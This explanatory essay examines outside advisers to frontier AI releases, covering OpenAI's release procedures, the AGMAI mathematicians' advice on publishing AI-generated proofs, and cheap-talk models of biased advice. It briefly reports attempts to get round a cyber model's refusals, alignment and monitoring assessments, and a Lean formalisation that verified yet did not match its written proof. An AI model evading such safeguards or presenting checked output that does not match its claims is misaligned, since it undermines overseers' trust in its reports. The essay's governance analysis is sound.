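# Outside advice on the release of frontier AI: what advisers without decision authority can change

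## What it means to consult outsiders on a release, and who decides

Outside advice on the release of frontier AI is advice that a company seeks from people it does not employ before releasing a highly capable AI model it has built. The advisers may be scientists, testing organisations, government staff or members of the public. They can argue for a delay or a safeguard, but the company, usually called the developer, makes the decision and can go ahead without their agreement.

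A frontier model is a general-purpose model that can write, program, analyse and operate software across many fields, at or beyond the best performance yet reached. Partnership on AI uses roughly this test in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, based on whether a model significantly advances on the current state of the art. The standard rises as models improve, so a frontier model may be ordinary two years later. Lawmakers wanted a fixed standard, so they set thresholds for the computation used in training: 10^26 operations in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and 10^25 for the European Union's presumption that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk".

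### What a release decision contains

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make a model, a feature or results that a model has produced available, and if so when, to whom and with which safeguards. A developer can release results without releasing the model, for example by publishing mathematics that the model produced. The nine mathematicians of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) advise on this kind of release.

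The most restrictive option is to withhold the model, so that only the developer's own staff and perhaps a few outside testers use it. The next is to limit access to users the developer has picked. OpenAI did this on 5 November 2026 with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* that the model went first to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers of the same programme within weeks, so the restriction was also the first stage of a rollout.

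A developer can also open a model to everyone, either through its own servers or by publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor its use, change it or switch it off. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and run the model, and Partnership on AI warns that the developer can then, in effect, no longer retire the systems that others build from those weights.

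A developer can change a model's safeguards separately from who gets access to it. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, which put it in the highest risk class, "Critical", under OpenAI's own rules. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It had also trained the model to refuse more requests for harmful cyber assistance. In a set of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of such requests, against 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had added monitoring that halts suspicious activity, and it planned to give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers before other defenders. An adviser with no prospect of stopping the release might still have changed its timing, its safeguards or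 who got access first.

### Who decides inside the developer

Decision authority is the recognised power to approve, delay or block a release. At OpenAI the written rules place it with the chief executive, under the eye of the board. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under it, a release goes through these steps:

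1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI's own leaders from several departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. It can first ask for deeper research, which may include tests by outside experts.
3. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways in which harm could come about and the measures against each. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or recommend different conditions of release.
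4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
5. The Safety and Security Committee of the board can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has less power than its place in this sequence suggests. OpenAI's leadership chooses the chair and appoints the members for one-year terms. The leadership can also decide without the group, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". For changes to the framework, too, the group makes recommendations and the leadership decides.

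The group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion on its evidence, which it then weighs with the rest of the material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules, uses similarly permissive wording, saying that OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts. On this route, outside experts advise a group that itself only advises, so their warnings can be weakened twice before they reach the person who decides.

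It is unclear how long this arrangement will last. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May 2026, it still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, much of which dates from 2023, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI also disputes a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team, which does this work, in July. It says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

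Other developers arrange the last step differently. Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together, while under Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities went to internal councils for approval. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail, and the median score on that point was zero. The researchers found it unclear across the industry who makes the final decision or holds a veto. They scored only documents, so a company may have clearer lines of command than it has published, but an outside adviser who has only the documents may still not know whom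 to persuade.

### The outsiders, and how far they take part

An outside adviser is a person or body that the developer does not employ, that gives or offers a view on a release, and that cannot decide it. Developers turn to several kinds, with different questions for each:

- An advisory council is a small standing group of experts in one field, such as mental health or mathematics. The developer asks its members what a release would do in that field and how to limit the damage. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported the company's plan for a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders.
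- An outside assessor is an organisation that tests or inspects models and reports what it finds. The question here is what a model can do and whether the safeguards hold. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors of its models' alignment (whether they act as people intend), safeguards and monitoring.
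- A public panel is a large sample of ordinary people. A developer can ask them which risks they would accept for which benefits, or how a model should behave where people's values differ.
- A government institute, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, tests models for dangers to national security and public safety. It can draw on knowledge that companies lack: OpenAI concedes that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

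Any of these can take part to different degrees. A widely used scale from the International Association for Public Participation divides participation into five levels according to what the organiser promises. The examples in the right-hand column apply the scale to a release.

| Degree | What the organiser promises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | To tell people what it plans or has decided | The developer publishes a model's test results at launch |
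| Consult | To hear views and report how they counted | Experts comment on a draft safeguard |
| Involve | To work with people throughout, so that their concerns shape the options | Clinicians help to write the tests that a chatbot must pass |
| Collaborate | To look for a solution together and follow advice as far as possible | A council and the developer draft the conditions of release |
| Empower | To carry out what the participants decide | The release needs an outside body's consent |

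Advice gives way to authority between "collaborate" and "empower". Up to that point, the developer may listen closely to its advisers, share drafts with them and accept nearly everything they suggest, but it can still overrule them. Outsiders have authority when they can hold back a release that the developer wants to go ahead with. This authority can be narrow. A body whose only power was to delay any launch by thirty days would have authority over the date.

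In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) describe outsiders at most laboratories as only advisers, who can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop the laboratory from acting. They do not count this as control, which they say requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or constrain the action while doing so still alters the outcome. They argue that a contract could give an outsider the power to stop an action, and that a law could make that power enforceable. By the same reasoning, a government's request to limit a release is also advice if no law backs it, even though the government is an unusually powerful adviser.

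How much outsiders participate is up to the organiser, and depends on when it decides. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal to the Council of Europe, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) would have a project team first identify the stakeholders, then reflect on its own position, then set an objective for the engagement, and only then pick a method. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk-management standards treat consultation as running alongside every stage from planning to mitigation. A developer that first consults its advisers in the week of the launch has probably settled most of the options already, and can offer them little more than a chance to comment.

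### Responsibility, stake and influence

A person has responsibility for a decision when they must answer for it in law, at work or before the public, and a stake in it when its outcome affects them. The two often go together because people who decide usually also gain or lose by the result, but a person can have one without the other.

| | Responsible | Not responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Has a stake | The developer's leadership, which makes the decision and whose company gains or loses by it | A member of an affected profession, such as a programmer who maintains software in which a new model finds flaws |
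| Has little or no stake | A salaried compliance officer who signs the legal filings and owns no shares | A statistician from an unrelated field who checks the design of a safety test |

According to CNA, OpenAI sent the maintainers of Linux, the widely used operating system, 304 critical findings about it, along with proposed patches. Somebody has to review those, whether or not OpenAI consulted the maintainers about releasing the model that produced them.

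The compliance officer's cell is less stable than the others because anyone who can lose a job over a decision has a stake in how it turns out. Rosenbacke and colleagues think this is desirable. In their idea of control, the person who can say no should also have something to lose by staying silent. They add that a record of who decided, and why, provides only answerability, whereas accountability requires that the explanation can lead to a consequence, such as a correction or a sanction.

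The developer remains legally responsible for a release. OpenAI assigns compliance with the Californian act to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the European code of practice to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk for European purposes. It assigns none of this responsibility to outside experts. Under the Californian act, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. An outside adviser therefore normally belongs in the right-hand column of the table, whether or not they have a stake.

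Someone without the right to decide may still have a great deal of influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, models a principal with formal authority, the right to choose among projects, and an agent who can only recommend one. Each tries to learn which projects are good; the principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. A principal who succeeds picks their own favourite. One who fails will accept an informed agent's proposal, because some projects are disastrous and choosing blind is worse. The agent thus has real authority, meaning effective control over the choice, with probability (1 − E)e. If the principal's favourite is worth B to the principal and the agent's favourite is worth αB on average, where α measures how far their interests agree, the principal can expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, not counting the effort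 of learning. Applied to a release, the model implies that advisers have most influence where the developer knows little and trusts their aims. It also implies that outsiders who see only what the developer chooses to show them have less influence, because they start with a small e.

### What would make the advice worth having

The value of advice on a release depends on whether it brings new information, whether it changes the decision, and whether the changed decision is better. New information includes judgements the developer could not have formed alone, such as how patients or mathematicians would receive a product. Uptake is the extent to which advice changes a decision, and people outside the company can seldom observe it. OpenAI reports that Astra was delayed and that outsiders red-teamed it (deliberately tried to make it misbehave), but does not attribute the delay to any outsider's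 advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of releases stopped.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in ten chance of a serious flaw. Opening it to everyone is worth 10 if the flaw is absent and −200 if it is present, while restricting it to selected users is worth 4 either way. Without advice, opening the model has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the developer restricts it and gets 4. If an adviser can tell for certain whether the flaw exists, the developer can open the model nine times in ten and restrict it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. That is 5.4 more than restricting the model without advice, and the advice usually leads to a wider release. But even perfectly accurate advice is worth nothing if the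 developer would restrict the model whatever the adviser found.

"Better" is the hardest of the three to establish because real decisions do not come with such numbers. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge a decision by the evidence disclosed and the warnings answered at the time, because the outcome does not reliably show how careful the decision was. Judging a decision also requires choosing whose gains and losses to count. If a release is delayed by a month so that software maintainers can fix flaws in their code, the developer loses a month of sales, and the two may never agree on whether the advice to delay was good.

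## The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on releasing AI-generated results

In the autumn of 2026, nine mathematicians advised OpenAI on how to publish several hundred proofs that one of its unreleased models had produced. Their group, AGMAI, states on its website that it has no decision-making power at any AI company and that each company is responsible for its own decisions. The group published its advice a week before OpenAI acted, so anyone can compare the advice with what OpenAI did.

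### The quarrel over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for the answer since 2000. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an answer. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI formează un grup consultativ pentru matematică*, the company's AI agents took about 88 hours, and OpenAI then had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument.

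The mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could help the field only after serious rewriting.

There was also a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's result drew on his unpublished work, and Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that he also accused the company of pressing him not to credit Alpöge. After an internal investigation, OpenAI said that its system had no access to his private data and that the two projects dealt with different equations. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved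 One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the company acknowledged turning its model on the Clay Institute's prize problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argued that mathematicians solve problems as a means to understanding, and that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions that new ideas come from. They also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. By early October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other mathematicians had signed, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

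Mathematicians had made several of these complaints before the Navier–Stokes proof. In June a working group of 16 researchers had released the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. According to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, the group objected to unreliable proofs, missing citations and results that companies announced by press release without a paper. OpenAI therefore had a fair idea of what mathematicians wanted before it asked any of them for advice.

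### How the group came about, and on what terms

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board of its own, but they declined. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, explained in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that they wanted no special relationship with OpenAI and wanted to be free to give any company the same advice. They set up an independent group instead, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited the other members themselves. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, hosts the group.

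The group announced itself on 21 September. The same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had since resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but did not say which ones. OpenAI had begun training the model only on 28 August. The group's first task was to advise on how to release the results.

The members are unpaid. They publish their recommendations, may offer OpenAI unsolicited advice, and may comment publicly on the company's effect on mathematics. Martin Hairer, another of the nine, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026), an essay on the blog Proofs and Prompts, that nobody outside the nine takes part in their conversations and that the Institute provides their legal and technical support. He adds that they have signed nothing that restricts what they say in public or whom they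 consult, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". Such requirements would have little purpose unless OpenAI shared unpublished material, so the members presumably learned something about the results before other mathematicians did.

WAM's *OpenAI forms independent math and AI advisory group* (2026) lists the subjects on which OpenAI wanted advice as the review and sharing of new results, academic and professional standards, and how its tools could support research and learning. OpenAI expressly excluded one subject, writing in a passage that NPR quotes that the group would not advise "on how to pace our internal progress on mathematics". Yet by OpenAI's own account, the pace of that progress had surprised its mathematicians and started the internal discussions about informing the field. The exclusion limited the advice OpenAI undertook to hear, but the group could still raise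 the subject in public, and did so eight days later.

### Why join, and for whom the nine speak

Hairer had signed the medallists' letter, and he joined AGMAI without much confidence in OpenAI. He thought the laboratories might ignore the group's advice, and he expected them to try to "spin" whatever it said, with a publicity machine far larger than anything mathematicians could produce. He joined anyway, mostly because of what he thought would follow from a refusal. Mathematicians who would not answer when a company asked how to do better could hardly complain about its behaviour afterwards, even if it had asked in bad faith. Refusing would also have made it easy for OpenAI to portray them as out-of-touch luddites. And because the letter had called on the companies to address these problems urgently, he thought it hypocritical to turn down the first chance for the two sides to communicate.

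These reasons for talking to OpenAI give no grounds for expecting it to listen, as Jérôme Buzzi argued in a comment under the essay. If the companies cared at all about academic standards, he wrote, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them meet those standards. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise among themselves. Buzzi is right that OpenAI did not need nine eminent outsiders to learn that papers should cite earlier work. But mathematicians employed by OpenAI could not have publicly asked it to stop and kept their jobs.

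Hairer concedes that the nine "clearly don't form a representative sample" of a profession with strong and varied opinions. Every institution on the membership list is in Western Europe or the United States, and all nine hold established posts, although the Leiden Declaration had warned that AI would disproportionately affect students and early-career mathematicians. How much this matters depends on the question. Nine senior mathematicians know what a properly written paper looks like, and few colleagues would dispute their account of it. They don't have the same authority to say whether the field wants hundreds of machine-made proofs, a question on which it is badly divided.

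AGMAI tried to make up for this by asking for opinions through a form on its website. More than 600 people replied within about a week. AGMAI asked them about the situation OpenAI had created, in which a company announces that many results exist but gives no details. The respondents were volunteers, who may feel more strongly than most. AGMAI reports that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported its recommendations, but a plurality can be less than half. The survey is still better evidence of opinion in the field than nine people's impressions of their colleagues.

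### The recommendations of 29 September

Some laboratories test advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking them to stop, though the rest of the document assumes they will refuse. The nine write that they do not endorse the practice. According to The Indian Express, they fear a two-tier system in which the laboratories get ahead of everyone else and mathematicians become estranged from their own discipline.

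The remaining advice is for laboratories that carry on regardless. It starts from the norm that anyone who writes a mathematical paper understands the argument, has verified it personally and takes full responsibility for it. A person can now prompt a model and obtain a proof without being able to do any of this. AGMAI therefore distinguishes between papers by whether anyone understands them. It advises a mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it to post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks, as usual.

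If nobody understands the result yet, the laboratory should first release the work promptly in a usable form, with the literature searched and cited, the proof written in the ordinary style of the field, and a record of how the model produced it. It should then pay for the work that people need to do to understand it. The group wants existing non-profit institutions with established procedures, rather than the laboratory or AGMAI, to choose who gets the money, so that a company cannot steer the field by funding the parts it likes.

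### What OpenAI did on 6 October

A week later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. It announced on X that it had been consulting AGMAI and had "drawn on their advice and public recommendations" (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems*, 2026). Most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, and the average published result used computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes some exceptions, including a paper on the Riemann zeta function that people had edited for readability.

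Accounts of what OpenAI disclosed do not fully agree. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* states that the company released neither the prompts nor computing times for individual problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, citing Scientific American, also says the prompts were missing. Yet the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes a line from the prompt telling the model to resolve the problem in full even if it is "open". At least some of the wording had therefore become public, though nobody reports a complete set of prompts.

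Formal proofs are also hard to count. At release, 127 of the 372 results, about a third, came with a Lean version. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later put the share at about 42 per cent of the main results, which fits OpenAI's promise to keep adding more. Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية* gives 42 per cent as the share without a formal proof, which is probably a slip. Only Elbadil claims that OpenAI left out the machine-readable data linking each paper to its formal proof, so the table lists this as unknown.

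AGMAI did not use its own list to assess OpenAI's release. According to Elbadil, it left that to mathematicians in general. The assessments below are based on OpenAI's statements and press reports of what the company published.

| What AGMAI recommended | What OpenAI did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Published results from such a model and said that it would go on testing (The Indian Express) | Not followed |
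| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released them 15 days after announcing that they existed | Followed |
| Search the literature and cite the origin of ideas | Promised better citations in future releases (Engadget) | Unknown |
| Write proofs in the normal style of the field | Had one paper edited by people; promised better exposition in future | Unknown |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code; said that it was exploring alternatives hosted by the community | Not followed |
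| Give each paper a lasting identifier for citation | Published a protocol for citing the papers; whether it includes such an identifier is unclear | Unknown |
| Record later changes | Promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public (The Free Press Journal) | Followed |
| Name the model | Did not name it (International Business Times) | Not followed |
| Publish the prompts | Reports conflict | Unknown |
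| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of the 372 groups | Partly followed |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average | Partly followed |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean versions for about a third at release and more later | Partly followed |
| Link each paper to its formal proof in machine-readable form | Reportedly did not | Unknown |
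| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how the laboratory chose them | Gave the total attempted, with no list of failures (Hindustan Times) | Partly followed |
| Do not use results as marketing | Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced "a new era of discovery"; the verdict turns on motive | Unknown |
| Fund human understanding and let independent non-profits allocate the money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences; who will allocate the money is unclear | Partly followed |

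The term "protocol for citations" is used for two different things. OpenAI supplied rules for citing its manuscripts, but mathematicians had complained that the manuscripts did not cite their work.

The model's success rate cannot be found by dividing 372 by the 4,000 problems, which gives about 9 per cent. International Business Times reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems that the company left out, and one group can contain several results. Without a list of the failures, mathematicians also cannot tell whether the model failed on harder problems or on problems of a particular kind. AGMAI had asked about failures on problems "of comparable difficulty" because the answer would show what the model cannot do.

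### How much of this was due to the advice

OpenAI did several of the things on AGMAI's list before the group existed. At the start of August, it published ten mathematical results obtained with an early version of its model Astra. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the repository for that release, which contained Lean proofs, a set of challenges that let an independent program recheck them, and a file giving the exact location of each main result in the code. AGMAI requested similar formal materials in September. OpenAI would probably have supplied Lean proofs in October whatever its advisers said.

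The count of attempts looks more like a result of the advice. Willison (2026) noted in August that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten problems but had not disclosed how many others it had tried without success. AGMAI asked for such a number on 29 September, and OpenAI gave one a week later. But the company had been hearing the same criticism from other people for two months, so AGMAI may have done no more than repeat it at the right moment. OpenAI's reporting of costs did not visibly improve. In August it had stated a dollar ceiling that held for every problem, and in October it gave an average in hours.

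AGMAI's effect on the timing is harder to judge. OpenAI said in September that it wanted to inform mathematicians and asked for help coordinating a release, so it evidently meant to publish at some point. AGMAI's call for release as soon as possible may have brought the date forward, or it may have fit an existing plan. OpenAI also says it drew on the group's advice as well as its public recommendations. If some of that advice was private, the nine may have had influence that the table does not show, for instance by talking OpenAI out of something worse.

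OpenAI mostly complied with the requests that were easy to meet. It could count the problems it had posed and keep old versions of papers without changing its research. The first request would have ended a line of work that the company uses to measure its models and in which it competes with Anthropic. This fits Aghion and Tirole's account of influence, in which a recommendation carries weight to the extent that the two sides' interests agree. OpenAI and the mathematicians both benefit from readable papers, but they disagree about whether a company should be producing them in secret.

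### The request that OpenAI set aside

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), a US professional body, condemned it. AHM (2026) wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work, that OpenAI had ignored "the central premise of the Advisory Group's position", and that releasing over 700 files at once demonstrated power and not scholarship. It called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. AHM reportedly has 752 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so it was unlikely to approve. But its main factual claim is correct, since AGMAI opened by asking the laboratories to stop and OpenAI did not. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, drawing on the New York Times, also reports that OpenAI did not follow this request. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had hosted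 AGMAI's announcement on his blog in September. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, he shared AHM's statement, which does not necessarily mean he agreed with it.

AHM overstated the evidence when it wrote that OpenAI had claimed to derive its legitimacy from AGMAI. OpenAI had said only that it consulted the group and drew on its advice. When it published the results, before the complaint, OpenAI said that it would keep testing its most advanced models on mathematics and other sciences because AI could eventually give researchers new tools for discovery, and that it hoped to extend human knowledge. This is a reason for doing the research, but it doesn't answer AGMAI's objection to doing it on a model that nobody else can use.

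Hairer's worry about spin proved justified, although much of the spin came from journalists and bloggers. Engadget reported that OpenAI's "new advisory group" had confirmed the breakthroughs. AGMAI had not endorsed the findings, and it had taken care not to be OpenAI's group. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in a post that thezvi reproduces that OpenAI had released the results "on the recommendation of its advisory group", and he named two of its most famous members. This is partly true, since AGMAI did recommend prompt release of any results that existed, but readers could not tell from his wording that the same people had asked OpenAI not to produce such results.

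The advice was easy to misread because AGMAI stated both what it wanted and what it would settle for, which gave OpenAI a list it could follow in part and cite in full. If the nine had stopped after the first request, OpenAI would have had no recommendations to draw on, and mathematicians might have received the same 722 manuscripts with less documentation. The underlying disagreement between Hairer and AHM is over whether that documentation justifies the nine lending their reputations, and better compliance by OpenAI would not settle it.

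In a short statement on the evening of the release, AGMAI called the publication the beginning of a process of human understanding, not its completion. The statement did not praise OpenAI for following some of the group's advice or rebuke it for not following the rest.

### Publishing results is not releasing a model

On 6 October OpenAI released results but not the model. The company said it was working towards a responsible release of the model but gave no date. AGMAI's detailed recommendations do not cover what the public should be able to do with the model or which safeguards it needs.

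This limits how far the case applies to the release of frontier models. A mistaken proof wastes readers' time and may mislead those who build on it, but its publisher can correct it. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after somebody found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. A company cannot undo an attack that a criminal has carried out with its model. Those at risk from the manuscripts were also mostly mathematicians, who could lose credit or see years of work overtaken. When asked about wider guardrails for AI, Wood replied that she was "not expert enough" to speak about AI systems in general.

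The nine could also do their work with little help from OpenAI. Anyone trained in mathematics can read a proof and see whether its author has cited the right papers. An adviser on a model's release needs to know how the model behaves under attack, which means testing it or relying on the company's tests. Even in mathematics, outsiders could not check every claim. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that people should treat this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

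The relationship between the developer and its advisers does carry over. A developer that consults outsiders about a model can likewise define their task, choose among their recommendations and mention their names at launch. An outsider considering such an invitation faces the same choice as Hairer. Outside advisers on a dangerous model will often argue for keeping it from the public, whereas AGMAI objected to research on a model that the public could not use. A developer that heard from both groups could not satisfy both by being more cautious.

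### After the release

A few days before OpenAI's release, Meta announced that its model Muse Spark had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems, ETV Bharat reports. The mathematicians were co-authors and worked in the ordinary chat window that any user can open. AGMAI's opening request does not affect this way of working. Papers with named authors who understand them can go through preprints and journals as usual. The scale was much smaller than that of OpenAI's release.

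OpenAI claimed three more results on 26 October, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes how differently the company treated them. It published the model's output for two: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle in any number of dimensions, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third claim was that Yang–Mills theory, on which physicists base much of their account of the universe, has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it.

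Three days later mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London, where many complained that the laboratories were not keeping their promises of transparency. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge had shown on 6 October that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof, though verified by Lean, did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thought the code probably did contain a valid solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two distinct proofs. AGMAI's request for data linking each paper to its formal version was aimed at this kind of confusion.

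The physicists' committee seems to have more power than AGMAI had. Its members said that before they release the proof they "would like to be convinced that it is correct", which suggests that the decision is theirs, though it is unclear whether OpenAI could overrule them. If it cannot, the company has handed over the kind of release decision on which it only took advice in September. This arrangement did not make the mathematicians at the Royal Society any happier, because they still could not read the proof.

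## What follows when advisers do not answer for the outcome

AGMAI disclaims responsibility for what companies do with its advice, and most outside advisers could do the same. If a developer releases a model on their advice and it does harm, no regulator fines them and no board dismisses them. They also lose no sales if the developer holds back a useful model on their advice. The natural objection is that they have little reason to advise well.

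Advisers who do not answer for the outcome may not work hard. Reading several hundred pages of test results takes days, and someone who will never have to defend a conclusion can skim them. They may also recommend too much caution, because the harm it does falls on other people. Suppose a developer asks a psychiatrist whether its chatbot should talk to users about suicidal thoughts. If the psychiatrist says yes and a user dies, reporters may print the psychiatrist's name. If the psychiatrist says no, some users lose a conversation that would have helped them, but nobody will trace that loss back to the advice. Saying no is therefore safer for the psychiatrist, however small the risk to users. Advisers may also try to impress colleagues or journalists, who will often praise a denunciation more than a list of repairs.

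Carelessness can make advice wrong in any direction, while a preference for caution pushes it only one way. A developer that knows how cautious an adviser is can still only partly correct for the excess caution.

### How much a biased adviser can convey

Economists call advice cheap talk when the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the decider cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that when the two want different things, the adviser in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) repaired an error in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

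The standard example can be read as a release decision. Let t be the level of restriction, from 0 (open to everyone) to 1 (withheld), that the developer would choose if it knew everything about a model's dangers. The adviser knows t, but the developer considers every value equally likely. After hearing the adviser, the developer chooses a level y and suffers a loss of (y − t)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The adviser's loss is (y − t − b)², so the adviser always wants the restriction to be b higher than t, and the developer knows this.

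The adviser cannot credibly give exact advice here. If the developer believed any number the adviser reported, the adviser would report t + b to get the extra restriction it wants. The developer would soon stop believing the numbers. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the professor compares this to an adviser who favours military intervention but, instead of admitting it, tells the president that the conflict is very serious.

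Vaguer advice can still be credible. Suppose the adviser can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at c. On hearing "low", the developer chooses the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "high", it chooses (1 + c)/2. An adviser who finds that t is exactly c must be indifferent between the two words, or the line would move. This adviser wants c + b, so c + b must lie halfway between the developer's two choices, which gives c = ½ − 2b. For b = 0.05, the line is at 0.4. An adviser who sees a t of 0.35 would like a restriction of 0.40. Saying "low" produces 0.20, while saying "high" produces 0.70, which overshoots by more than 0.20 falls short, so the adviser tells the truth.

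With more messages, the same reasoning makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. The ranges must fit between 0 and 1, which limits how many messages the adviser can use. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the condition for N messages as b < 1/(2N(N − 1)), so b must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. An adviser with b = 0.05 can therefore use at most three. The three ranges have lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, with cut-points at about 0.13 and 0.47.

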